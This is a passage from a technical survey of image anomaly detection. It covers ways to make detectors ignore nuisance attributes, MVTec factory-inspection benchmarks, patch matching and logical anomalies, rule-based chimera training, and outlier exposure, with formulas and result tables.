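A generic representation can be enough when the anomalies differ from normal data in many ways at once. Hoshen cites an experiment in which human proteins were normal and virus proteins were anomalous. A nearest-neighbour method using features from a general protein model separated them with an AUROC of 98.7%.

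The method fails when nobody can say in advance which attributes matter. Hoshen's main example is scientific discovery. Fleming noticed that bacteria were missing around the mould in his dishes, but he had no reason beforehand to record the distance between bacteria and mould. As a smaller step towards this problem, Hoshen asks researchers to find the most anomalous image in ImageNet. A detector that compares colours would probably pick a different image from one that compares objects or camera angles, and there is no basis for preferring either choice because ImageNet has no definition of normal and no indication of which attributes count.

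## Telling the detector what to ignore

Suppose a city trains a detector of traffic violations on videos of ordinary traffic in which every bus driver happens to be a man and every taxi driver a woman. A woman driving a bus lawfully would look unlike anything in the normal data, so most detectors would probably flag her. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) start from this example in *Red PANDA*. In their method, the user first names an attribute that should never cause an alarm, here the driver's gender, and the detector learns a representation that leaves it out.

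The city can list violations such as speeding, failing to yield and parking in a fire lane, but people also drive badly in ways that nobody has written down. It can say that gender is irrelevant, though, because the law requires this or because it knows enough about traffic. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it far more realistic to ask users for irrelevant attributes than for the relevant one. The labels are often easy to get too. A system with several fixed cameras already records which camera took each picture, and a company may have its customers' self-identified age and gender on file. Otherwise, a pretrained network can often supply them. CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures, sorted images of shoes into photographs and sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

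This kind of guidance leaves many attributes unspecified. The city hasn't mentioned the weather or the colour of the bus, but the detector still has to treat them somehow. Red PANDA starts from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, and Cohen and colleagues say such a network tends to emphasise the main object in the centre of the picture. So the detector's treatment of anything the user doesn't mention still depends largely on ImageNet.

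### How Red PANDA removes an attribute

The contrastive methods in the section on CIFAR-10 push apart the codes (the lists of numbers) of all the different images in a batch. If a batch contains both men and women, placing them in separate regions is one way to keep the codes apart, so gender can easily stay in the code. Red PANDA compares men only with men and women only with women. For each image $x_i$ with nuisance label $n_i$, training minimises

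$$\log \sum_{j:\; n_j = n_i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i),\, f(x_j))},$$

where $f$ is the network that computes the code and sim is again the cosine similarity. The loss falls as the codes within a group move apart, and codes that have moved as far apart as possible are spread evenly over a sphere. *A Contrastive Objective for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2022), an earlier paper by two of the three researchers, introduced this loss and explains why it works. If the codes of every group are spread evenly over the same sphere, a code gives no information about which group it came from.

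A network could achieve an even spread and still discard useful information, so two other losses counteract this. One rewards the network for giving similar codes to an image and a slightly altered copy, such as a blurred one. The other trains a second network, a generator, to rebuild the image from its code and its nuisance label, here the driver's gender. Since the generator receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to include it, but it should include the rest of the picture.

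A new image then gets an anomaly score from its similarity to the closest normal image, without any label. Cohen and colleagues argue that the codes have enough dimensions for dense and sparse regions to remain distinguishable despite the even spread, so anomalies can still fall in sparse regions.

### Testing with unusual but normal images

An ordinary test wouldn't show whether the woman in the bus sets off an alarm, because such tests seldom include normal inputs with new combinations of attributes. Cohen and colleagues built tests that do. They call a normal image a pseudo-anomaly if its combination of relevant and nuisance attributes never occurs in training, and a familiar image if its combination does occur. They then report three AUROCs:

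- The anomaly score is the probability that a true anomaly scores higher than a normal image of either kind.
- The pseudo-anomaly score is the probability that a pseudo-anomaly scores higher than a familiar image. The ideal is 50%, since the detector should treat the two alike.
- The relative score is the probability that a true anomaly scores higher than a pseudo-anomaly.

Cars3D shows car models from different directions. Five models were anomalies, the camera angle was the nuisance, and the training data lacked one normal model at each of 24 angles. SmallNORB contains pictures of toy animals, people and vehicles. One object from each category was an anomaly, the camera direction was the nuisance, and the training data again lacked one normal object at each direction. Edges2Shoes pairs photographs of shoes with outline sketches of them. Slippers were the anomalies, the type of picture was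 the nuisance, and the training data contained no photographs of sandals and no sketches of boots.

| Collection | Detector | Anomaly score | Pseudo-anomaly score (ideal 50%) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Nearest neighbour, ImageNet features | 94.6% | 56.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars3D | MeanShifted | 94.3% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Cars3D | CSI (Tack and colleagues) | 60.6% | 57.9% | 53.8% |
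| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 98.5% | 50.6% | 98.0% |
| SmallNORB | Nearest neighbour, ImageNet features | 90.8% | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| SmallNORB | MeanShifted | 94.8% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| SmallNORB | CSI | 61.8% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 95.3% | 58.1% | 94.3% |
| Edges2Shoes | Nearest neighbour, ImageNet features | 50.0% | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| Edges2Shoes | MeanShifted | 48.6% | 79.0% | 38.6% |
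| Edges2Shoes | CSI | 57.4% | 87.3% | 41.2% |
| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 78.1% | 71.1% | 71.9% |

MeanShifted adapts ImageNet features to the normal data with a contrastive loss. On SmallNORB its anomaly score is almost the same as Red PANDA's, but it ranks pseudo-anomalies above familiar images 87.0% of the time, against 58.1% for Red PANDA. This difference barely affects the anomaly score because pseudo-anomalies are a minority of the normal test images. Red PANDA's rate averaged 55.3% over three repeated runs, so its improvement over MeanShifted is much larger than the variation between runs.

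A pseudo-anomaly score near the ideal 50% means little on its own, because random scoring would also reach it. CSI gets 55.6% on SmallNORB, but it can hardly tell anything apart there. To check that the separate losses matter, the researchers also trained a version with one contrastive loss for all images together. On SmallNORB, its anomaly score was 80.5% and its pseudo-anomaly score was 72.8%.

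The results on Edges2Shoes are more mixed. Cohen and colleagues write that their detector gives pseudo-anomalies higher scores than true anomalies, but their relative score of 71.9% means that the slipper, the true anomaly, usually scores higher. Red PANDA is the only detector in the table that does clearly better than chance at finding slippers. However, it wrongly ranks unusual sandals and boots above familiar shoes 71.1% of the time, more often than plain nearest neighbours (63.1%) or the version with a single loss (64.2%). This may be partly because those two detectors were close to guessing.

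All three collections are tidy, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that methods for separating out an attribute work less well on pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions.

### Equal distributions and mismatched individuals

The user wants two videos that differ only in the driver's gender to get about the same code. Red PANDA has no such pairs to train on, so it gives men and women the same *distribution* of codes instead. Cohen and colleagues note that this is necessary but not sufficient for the codes of each pair to match, and that they often seem to match anyway.

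An example from Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows what can go wrong. We can tell it with washers. Normal washers are between 0 and 1 millimetre wider than the nominal size, the pictures have a brightness between 0 and 1, and both vary evenly and independently. The user wants to ignore brightness. Call the extra width $y$ and the brightness $z$, and suppose that the network learns the code

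$$r = \begin{cases} y + z & \text{if } y + z \le 1, \\ y + z - 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At any brightness, the codes of normal washers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the brightness can't be inferred from the code. A generator that receives $r$ and $z$ can compute $y$ exactly, so Red PANDA's reconstruction loss would not rule this code out. But a washer that is 0.3 millimetres too narrow, in a picture with brightness 0.8, gets a code of 0.5, which a normal washer could also have. If faulty washers are up to 1 millimetre too narrow, half of them get codes in the normal range, whereas all of them could be detected if the code were equal to the width. A real network may never learn such a contrived code, but nothing in the distributions prevents it.

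Zhang and Ranganath avoid such codes by also requiring the code to be independent of brightness among washers of the same width. But this requires labels for width, which the user hoped not to have to specify.

The other difficulty arises when the nuisance is correlated with something relevant. In the bus example, men drive all the buses and women all the taxis, so gender predicts the vehicle perfectly. A code with the same distribution for both genders then can't separate buses from taxis in the training data. The generator doesn't need the code to record the vehicle either, because it can draw a bus whenever it receives the label "man". A detector built on such a code might miss a taxi in a bus lane.

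Cohen and colleagues say that the relevant attributes must have somewhat similar distributions across the values of the nuisance, and they expect much worse results when these distributions overlap little. Their tests are much milder than their example. In Cars3D, each camera angle lacks only one of about 180 car models. Results were worst on Edges2Shoes, where photographs and sketches each lack a whole type of shoe, but photographs and sketches also look less alike than two views of a car.

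### Breaking the link between bird and background

Zhang and Ranganath studied these ties in out-of-distribution detection, where the training images have class labels. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, a classifier learns to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. The anomalies are scenes without any bird. A picture of water alone is hard to detect because the classifier has learned to rely on the background and confidently labels the picture "waterbird". Ming et al. had found in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that detection gets much worse as the tie between label and background grows stronger.

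The remedy is to weight the training images. An image with label $y$ and background $z$ gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of the birds on each background are the expected kind. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the bird, so a classifier gains nothing from using it. For detectors that measure distances between features, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty whenever another network can predict the background from the features and the label together.

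They explain that the weighting has to come before requiring independence, because when label and background nearly coincide, features that are independent of the background must also lose almost all information about the label. Red PANDA has the same problem with the buses, but a one-class learner can't use the weighting to solve it, because all its data carry the single label "normal" and there is no $p(y \mid z)$ to correct.

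On the version of Waterbirds with the weaker tie, weighting raised the AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%. Ming et al. had tried five established methods for making classifiers robust to new environments, which scored between 81.1% and 82.9%, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training. Absolute scores depend strongly on the random seed used to generate the collection, but the gain from weighting recurred across seeds. The penalty removed only part of the information about the background. The AUROC for predicting the background from the features fell from about 92% to 74%, and 50% would mean no information was left.

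The user doesn't always need a label for every picture. Zhang and Ranganath got similar results when they used the outer border of each image as a stand-in for its background. *Robust anomaly detection using NuRD* (2023), a talk on particle physics, applies related training to jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. Here the nuisance is a jet's mass. A detector that relies on mass may flag known physics as an anomaly or dismiss new physics as known.

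### Hospitals as environments

Red PANDA's tests contain new combinations of values that each occurred in training. A hospital that buys a detector trained elsewhere has a harder problem, because its staining chemicals and scanners may be new to the detector. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, train on normal data from several labelled environments, such as hospitals, and hope that a code that is the same across these will stay the same in others. They add a penalty to the training loss of an existing detector,

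$$\sum_{e \ne e'} \mathrm{MMD}\Big(p(\text{code} \mid \text{normal}, e),\; p(\text{code} \mid \text{normal}, e')\Big),$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are environments and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two clouds of codes are. Red PANDA pushes every group towards one fixed shape, whereas this penalty only pulls the groups towards each other, so it fits many kinds of detector.

They tested it on two collections of real photographs. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and tumours are the anomalies. In the version reported here, the detectors were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from the other two. In Waterbirds, waterbirds are normal and land birds are anomalies. Only 184 training images showed a waterbird against water, while 3,498 showed one against land. All the test images had water backgrounds. The table gives AUROCs,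 averaged over the two test hospitals for Camelyon17.

| Detector | New hospitals, no penalty | New hospitals, penalty | Birds on water, no penalty | Birds on water, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 75.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% | 69.8% |
| Reverse distillation | 70.9% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| CFA | 60.1% | 60.3% | 70.5% | 75.9% |
| MeanShifted | 71.5% | 73.9% | 62.9% | 72.6% |
| CSI | 55.6% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 67.4% |
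| Red PANDA | 69.6% | 76.1% | 69.1% | 72.1% |

STFPM and reverse distillation train one network to imitate another on normal images and flag inputs where the two disagree. CFA fine-tunes a pretrained network. The penalty helped everywhere, but by less than a point for two detectors on the hospital data. Red PANDA already tries to remove a labelled attribute, yet it improved by more than six points on that data, which suggests that its own losses had left a good deal of information about the hospital in the code. On the bird data, the penalty also raised every detector's score on the familiar land background, which Carvalho and colleagues attribute to codes that carry less irrelevant variation.

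A code can also be stable across environments and still be useless. In one of their small examples, normal points have two equal coordinates, like washers whose width equals their height, and a third number records the environment. A code that keeps only the width is the same in all environments, but it can't tell a round washer from an oval one. The code has to keep both width and height and drop the third number.

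A stronger penalty brings a detector closer to this failure. For images of the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours, a weight of 0 left the colours separate, a weight of 5 merged the colours but kept the digits distinct, and a weight of 150 merged the digits as well. Carvalho and colleagues suggest a simple search for the best weight, since performance rises and then falls as the weight grows. But using AUROC to compare weights requires labelled anomalies.

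The penalty also applies only to normal data, so nothing forces the codes of anomalies to be free of information about the environment. They conjecture that penalizing only normal data is enough as long as being an anomaly doesn't affect the style of the image.

### Nuisances without labels

More recent work tries to do without these labels. Yun and colleagues let users tell their detector in words which attributes to ignore, just as they could tell it to attend to glasses, and this needs no extra training data. They warn that ignoring attributes is often harder than attending to them, because the method has to remove *all* the irrelevant ones. To describe the glasses task by exclusion, a user would have to list hair, age, expression, background and much else. Any attribute they forget stays in the representation and makes the anomaly harder to detect.

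Cao and colleagues use altered copies of normal images in place of labels. When they measure the difference between a new image and the normal ones, they give less weight to the directions in which those alterations move the features, and they leave the network unchanged. They object to training the invariance into the network because the user then can't adjust its strength, or limit it to one part of the picture, without retraining. A person still decides what the detector ignores by choosing the alterations.

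*Beyond Normal References* (2026) uses the normal data to determine what to ignore. For each feature of an abnormal image, the method finds the most similar normal features and the directions in which they differ from each other. It then removes these directions from the abnormal feature's deviation, on the assumption that any variation between normal neighbours is noise. This treats variation in those directions as harmless, however large it is. If normal washers vary slightly in size, size could become one of the removed directions, and a washer twice the correct size would lose much of the deviation that distinguishes it.

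*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses nuisances that nobody has identified. It corrects each class's prototype, or typical example, for misleading features without using additional data. Like Zhang and Ranganath's method, it relies on classes, so it doesn't directly carry over to a detector trained on a single class of normal data.

### What the detector can no longer see

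Red PANDA assumes that the nuisance attribute never affects whether an input is an anomaly. If that assumption is wrong, the method can miss anomalies the user wants to find. On SmallNORB, it learns to ignore the direction from which a toy is photographed, so it would be a poor choice for a factory that needs to detect toys facing the wrong way on the conveyor belt.

In one of Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, training a detector based on feature distances to ignore colour made it worse at finding anomalies. The normal data were red and green images of the digits 0 and 1, and the anomalies were blue images of other digits. The training lowered the detector's AUROC from 99.5% to 65.0%, with large differences between runs afterwards. When colour and label were more strongly correlated, the AUROC fell only from 99.9% to 92.3%. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the harm to the loss of helpful colour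 information, unstable training, and an artificial task in which the digit only partly determines the label. On photographs, the same training did not harm distance-based detection of house numbers.

Removing even a correctly chosen nuisance can remove part of a real anomaly. The lighting and background directions that Cao and colleagues found carried about 48% of a defect's difference from normal in the first section, and 39% and 19% with two other networks. Deleting those directions outright would remove that much of the difference.

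An attribute may also matter only in combination with others, which Red PANDA's assumption rules out. Carvalho and colleagues mention a fraud detector that is trained on payments made mostly during business hours and wrongly learns to rely on the time of day. It flags honest customers who shop at night and misses a theft at noon. A bank could reasonably tell the detector to ignore the hour. A curator might do the same in the museum from the first section, since the paintings are the same at noon and at midnight. The detector would then give a stranger walking through the gallery at night the same code as an afternoon visitor.

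## Scratches, missing parts and changed lighting in factory inspection

Three widely used collections of product photographs from the company MVTec Software are based on three different definitions of an anomaly, even though an inspector can say whether a product is faulty. A detector that does very well on one collection can do badly on another.

Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) introduced the oldest collection, *MVTec AD*, which includes the toothbrushes and wood from earlier sections. Like Ahmed and Courville, they doubted tests that treat one class of object as normal and others as anomalies, and they wanted anomalies that differ from normal items only in small areas. Their 5,354 photographs show fifteen kinds of product and material. They made 73 types of defect by hand, including scratches, dents and contamination. They controlled the lighting closely but deliberately varied it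 for some objects.

*UniSLAD* (2026) notes that the cables, capsules and transistors also include faults in which parts are misplaced or missing rather than damaged. MVTec LOCO AD (2022), a set of 3,644 photographs, gives such faults about as much weight as damage. Every normal screw bag in it holds two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw. A bag with a broken screw has a structural anomaly, meaning a new local structure that normal photographs don't contain. A bag with two long screws and no short one has a logical anomaly, because it breaks a constraint that all the normal bags satisfy, though nothing in it is damaged. *SALAD* (2025) and other recent papers keep this distinction.

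MVTec AD 2 (2025) adds changes in lighting. According to *SuperAD* (2025), the dataset covers eight products under at least four lighting conditions each, including underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources. These changes are nuisance variation and should not raise an alarm, since an intact can is still normal in an overexposed picture. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents a similar dataset, with 120 photographs of each item from various angles and under ten kinds of lighting.

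| Collection | Should raise an alarm | Unusual, but should pass |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | A scratched screw | An intact screw at a new angle |
| MVTec LOCO AD | Two long screws and no short one | The usual screws in a new jumble |
| MVTec AD 2 | A damaged can under any lighting | An intact can in an overexposed picture |

### Comparing patches

Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, give a simple version of patch matching, the method behind many strong results on MVTec AD. It needs no training on the product:

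1. Cut each normal reference photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches.
2. Turn each patch into a list of features with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large stock of images without labels, and store all the lists in a memory bank $M$.
3. Do the same with a new photograph. For each of its patches $p$, find the distance to the closest stored patch,
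$$d(p) = \min_{m \in M}\left(1 - \frac{p \cdot m}{\|p\|\,\|m\|}\right).$$
4. Average the largest 1% of these distances, about ten of the 1,024, to get the anomaly score of the photograph.

The mean AUROC on MVTec AD was 96.5% with one reference photograph per category, 98.3% with sixteen, and 99.3% with all the training photographs. Using all the training photographs at a higher resolution raised it to 99.5%.

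The fourth step involves an assumption about defect size. Suppose three patches of a scratched item have a distance of 0.5 and all the others have 0.1. The average of the ten largest distances is 0.22, while the largest alone is 0.5. Using only the largest would favour tiny defects, but one odd patch on an intact item could then set off an alarm. On MVTec AD with one reference photograph, using only the largest lowered the AUROC from 96.5% to 95.0%. Damm and colleagues suggest other rules for factories that expect defects to cover much of the image, or only a single patch.

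Someone also has to decide whether the product's orientation matters. The screws in MVTec AD lie at random angles, so one reference photograph shows only one of many possible angles. When the researchers added rotated copies of that photograph to the memory bank, the AUROC for screws rose from 65.6% to 89.2%. But one of the faults in the transistor category is a transistor at the wrong angle. The detector found this fault without rotated copies and missed it with them, because the copies matched the faulty transistor well. Rotated copies also hurt detection on several printed circuit boards in VisA, a similar collection, probably because some of their faults are bent connectors. A user with hundreds of normal photographs could see that screws vary in angle and transistors don't, but a user with only one has to know this already.

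### Two blue wires

A normal photograph in the cable category shows three different wires. In a fault called Cable Swap, a second blue wire replaces one of the others. Every patch in the faulty image still matches a patch stored from the reference photograph, so the score is about as low as for an intact cable. Damm and colleagues measured a chance-level AUROC of 50.2% on this fault, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The detector does mark a bent wire, because it contains patches unlike any in the reference photograph.

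This is because each distance in the formula depends on whether a similar patch exists somewhere in the memory bank. The detector doesn't check how many times a patch occurs, where it sits, or whether some stored patch has no counterpart in the new image. DINOv2's features carry some information about the rest of the image, so a blue wire beside another blue wire could in principle produce different features, but the result suggests that any such difference was too small to help.

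We could also run the comparison backwards, from each stored patch to the closest patch in the new photograph. The stored patches showing the missing wire would then have no close match. But this check would still pass a box with two pushpins in a compartment that should hold one, because every patch in either photograph has a close match in the other. It could also flag a normal hazelnut for lacking a marking that the reference nut has.

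A detector with this blind spot can still have a nearly perfect average score on the benchmark. The cable category has eight types of defect. If they were equally common, a detector that found seven of them perfectly and guessed on Cable Swap would have an AUROC of 93.8% on cables. Damm and colleagues report 92.4% to 95.2% on that category, depending on the number of reference photographs. If the hypothetical detector were perfect on the other fourteen categories, it would average 99.6% across the benchmark.

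Damm and colleagues say they designed their method for low-level, sensory anomalies, and they call Cable Swap a semantic anomaly. By Hojjati and colleagues' stricter definition it would not be semantic, since a cable with two blue wires is still a cable. Calling the anomaly "logical" avoids this dispute, but a factory would reject the cable under any of these labels.

### From damage to missing parts

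By late 2026, detectors had nearly perfect scores on MVTec AD and two similar datasets, according to *EviRef* (2026). It attributes their weakness on logical faults to their shared assumption that an anomaly changes the appearance of some local region. Training on artificial damage doesn't remove this assumption. *LogicAL* (2024) points out that the usual ways of making artificial anomalies only destroy the appearance of normal images at random, so a detector trained on them can still miss faults where every component is flawless but the combination is wrong.

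Comparisons on LOCO support this. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested its detector, TFA-Net, against nine others. TFA-Net was the best on structural anomalies, with an AUROC of 85.4%, but on logical anomalies it came second to GCAD, a method designed for LOCO. One part of GCAD examines local features, and another compresses the whole image through a bottleneck, which forces it to learn how the parts of a normal image fit together. But on MVTec AD, GCAD reached only 93.1%, well below TFA-Net and about six points below patch matching with all the training photographs. The nine competitors all date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison shows that the ranking changes with the kind of fault, but not which detector is best today.

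Other pairs of detectors show the same pattern. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) found that PatchCore was slightly better than the paper's own detector on LOCO's structural anomalies, while the paper's detector was competitive on the logical ones. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that EfficientAD has impressive results on structural anomalies but underperforms on logical ones, where the paper's own method was the best on average. *PUAD* (2024) concludes from LOCO that conventional models are good at detecting structural anomalies and weak at detecting logical ones.

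One way to catch logical faults is to describe an image by its whole set of patches, for example by sorting the patches into types and counting them. If each of a cable's three wires covers 100 patches, a normal cable gives the counts 100, 100 and 100, while Cable Swap gives 200, 0 and 100, a clear difference. A small scratch, however, may change only three of the 300 patches. Two normal cables might differ by more than that if one lay slightly closer to the camera, so a detector needs some other part to find the scratch. Another family of methods divides the image into components, such as screws and washers, and learns the normal range of their number and size.

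Logical faults also make it harder to say where an anomaly is. A scratch occupies certain pixels, but a missing pushpin doesn't. In LOCO, the annotated region for a missing pin is the whole empty compartment, and a detector gets full marks once it has highlighted an area the size of one pin. In general, if $A$ is the annotated region, $P$ the highlighted region and $s$ the area that is enough, the score for one fault is

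$$\min\left(\frac{|A \cap P|}{s},\, 1\right).$$

The dataset's makers therefore had to choose both the region $A$ and the size $s$, whereas for a scratch they only had to mark the damaged pixels.

### The same product under another lamp

Patch matching can miss a Cable Swap because every patch of the faulty item has a match. Changed lighting causes the opposite problem, since many patches of an intact item may have no match. Damm and colleagues show a similar failure with no change in lighting. If the reference photograph shows a capsule turned so that its printed text is hidden, the detector treats the text on other normal capsules as an anomaly.

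*SuperAD* reports that the detector MSFlow scored 51.1% lower on MVTec AD 2's mixed-lighting test set than on its ordinary test set. The score measures how well a detector locates defects when at most 5% of normal pixels may be wrongly marked. *SuperAD* also puts the performance of mainstream methods below 30% on the hardest products, such as cans and rice. These figures can't be compared with AUROCs of 99% for ranking whole photographs, because finding the exact damaged pixels is harder. The drop under mixed lighting is a fair comparison, though, because both scores use the same detector and the same measure.

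The measured effect of changed lighting depends on how researchers pool the photographs. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of the detector INP-Former separately under each kind of lighting, comparing normal and damaged items in the same light. Under overexposure, their image AUROCs were slightly higher than under regular lighting, by 0.73 and 1.11 points. Under another change of lighting, one version lost 5.07 points of image AUROC and the other 1.72, but the second lost more on localisation (9.26 points against 4.28). The test used a single random seed and only 4 to 12 normal images for each combination of product and lighting, so the paper warns that individual differences are noisy.

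Even with far more photographs, such a comparison would miss the false alarms that matter most to a factory. Suppose intact items score 1 under regular light and 3 under bright light, while damaged items score 2 and 4. Within each lighting condition, the AUROC is 100%. If we mix the two, the AUROC falls to 75% because damaged items in regular light score below intact ones in bright light. A factory that set its threshold at 1.5 under regular light would reject every intact item once the light became brighter.

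A detector that handles one of these changes may not handle the other. *VID-AD* (2026) observes that datasets like MVTec AD 2 focus on visual defects and leave out logical defects under visual distraction. Its own dataset therefore contains images of logical defects under varying backgrounds, lighting and image quality. A detector for such data has to ignore large changes in every patch and still notice a single extra part.

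### Training on broken rules that nobody has photographed

If the requirement is a rule, the user can give it to the detector directly. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called chimera training, in which "the rule is supplied, not learned". The network learns to judge from an image whether a given rule holds, even though its training includes no images that break the rule.

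LOCO's cable connectors show why this is difficult. Two connectors are joined by a cable whose colour has to match their number of clamps. Suppose the rule is "if a connector has two clamps, the cable is yellow". An "if A, then B" rule is broken only when A is true and B is false, which never happens in normal photographs. If a network is trained only on those photographs, the correct answer is always "rule kept", so it can learn to give that answer whatever the image shows.

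Chimera training creates the missing case by combining features from two normal photographs. Suppose photograph 1 shows two clamps and a yellow cable, and photograph 2 shows three clamps and a blue cable. The network has one input for evidence about the number of clamps and another for evidence about the cable color. The two inputs can take features from different photographs, so training can pair the two clamps from photograph 1 with the blue cable from photograph 2.

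| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Two clamps? | Yellow cable? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | Photograph 1 | Yes | Yes | Rule kept |
| Photograph 2 | Photograph 2 | No | No | Rule kept |
| Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Yes | No | Rule broken |
| Photograph 2 | Photograph 1 | No | Yes | Rule kept |

The program computes each answer by logic from the labels of the two photographs, without having to draw a faulty connector. When it checks a real product, both inputs come from the same photograph. For longer rules, the researchers train a small network for each "and", "or" and "if" and combine the networks from the bottom up. The training photographs need labels for every concept in the rule, here the number of clamps and the colour of the cable, so the training data are normal but include a good deal of added information.

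The tests of the method used everyday photographs and videos, but no factory images. A photograph or video counted as an anomaly if its labels broke the rule. The simplest competing method estimates the probabilities of A and B separately and treats them as independent, so the chance of a broken rule is $p_A(1-p_B)$. The table gives the mean AUROC over the rules for each collection.

| Collection | Rules | Separate recognition | Same network, normal pairs only | Chimera training |
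|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (videos of colliding shapes) | 26 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Open Images (everyday photographs) | 16 | 82.1% | 50.0% | 89.9% |
| VidOR (home videos) | 35 | 49.0% | 50.0% | 72.4% |

The gain comes from the mixed pairs. The network learned nothing useful without them, and a single network that used them but lacked the small components did almost as well as the full method (82.9%, 89.3% and 70.8%). The method isn't always necessary, since separate recognition already reached 99.95% on still images of coloured shapes.

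### Where the rules come from

Ascárate and colleagues wrote some of their rules by hand, derived others from a hierarchy of object classes, and mined the rest from the labels by counting. For simple mined rules, the default settings keep "if A, then B" when A occurs in at least 5% of the training examples and B occurs in at least 99.5% of those examples.

Some of the rules define very odd anomalies. One for Open Images requires a picture with a land vehicle to contain both a bicycle and a car, so a photograph of a car alone breaks it. The detector reached an AUROC of 98.9% on this rule. Another, for the colliding shapes, requires that when a sphere hits a cube, the collision happens in the first half of the video and after one of the objects has entered the scene. Of 2,056 held-out videos with such a collision, 1,041 followed the rule and 1,015 broke it. The researchers needed many examples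 of both outcomes to measure an AUROC, so these are reasonable tests of whether a network can evaluate a rule, but they don't show that the rules pick out anything a user would call an anomaly.

Mining rules from normal data alone is especially risky. In LOCO, each cable colour always goes with a particular number of clamps, and a mismatch is a fault. In Cohen and colleagues' traffic example from the previous section, all the bus drivers are men, but a woman driving a bus should not raise an alarm. Both regularities hold in every normal example, so a program that counts co-occurrences would propose a rule for each. Ascárate and colleagues warn that mined rules can encode spurious correlations and raise the anomaly scores of legitimate but under-represented cases.

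*NeSyLAD* (Dahmardeh, Saadatpour and Setti, 2025) brings rule extraction to industrial inspection by dividing a photograph into components and working with symbolic rules about them. The method can explain its alarms in readable form, so an engineer could remove a rule that reflects only a coincidence. *Logical Anomaly Detection using Large Language Models* (Fučka and Skočaj) instead gives the detector the constraints as text.

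### What the factory has to hold still

Patch matching relies on the strong assumption that a fault changes the look of a few patches, which makes it possible to inspect a new product with one photograph and no training. Well-run factories also fix the camera, the lamps and often the position of the product, which removes much of the nuisance variation that detectors of faces or traffic have to ignore. Damm and colleagues note that industrial users can usually control how they collect their images. This control also lets users know whether to store rotated copies of the photograph.

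The assumption can fail when a lamp ages or when the factory switches from stamping parts to assembling them. If brighter light raises the scores of intact items, the factory will probably notice, because the detector will start rejecting good products. If the light dims and hides fine detail, scores may fall instead, as they did when Kauffmann and colleagues smoothed their images, and scratched items may pass. Monitoring the alarm rate on intact products would not reveal a new fault like Cable Swap, which leaves that rate unchanged. The factory would have to test the detector on a few wrongly wired cables to see whether it catches them.

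## Sample anomalies, expert feedback and written rules

If the factory makes a few wrongly wired cables to test its detector, it can also train the detector on some of them. This gives the detector information that photographs of good cables lack, but only about faults that somebody thought of. Users can also provide information by judging the inputs the detector flags or by writing a definition of an anomaly.

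### Photographs that stand in for anomalies

Real anomalies are rare, but examples from outside the normal data are easy to find. For a detector of odd cat photographs, almost any picture on the internet can serve as one. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on large sets of such examples, a method they called outlier exposure. They tested the detectors on a separate set of anomalies, so a detector could do well only by generalising beyond the examples used in training.

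The method adds a second term to whatever a network already minimises:

$$L_{\text{normal}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{outliers}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. Most of their experiments used classifiers with labelled classes and took the anomaly score from the probability of the most likely class, as Ahmed and Courville did. For an outlier $x'$ the extra term was

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x'),$$

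where $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ out of $k$. The term is smallest when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 10% for each class costs 2.3, and one that gets 91% for a single class and 1% for each of the others costs 4.2. The network therefore learns to be unsure about the stand-ins.

The table gives the AUROC without and with outlier exposure, averaged over several kinds of anomaly that the networks had not met in training.

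| Normal data | Stand-ins | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Photographs of scenes | ImageNet's 22,000 classes, less the usual 1,000 | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

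The sample anomalies used in training don't have to look like the anomalies the detector will face. When a network for house-number images was also trained on everyday photographs as sample anomalies, its AUROC for detecting small icons such as emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

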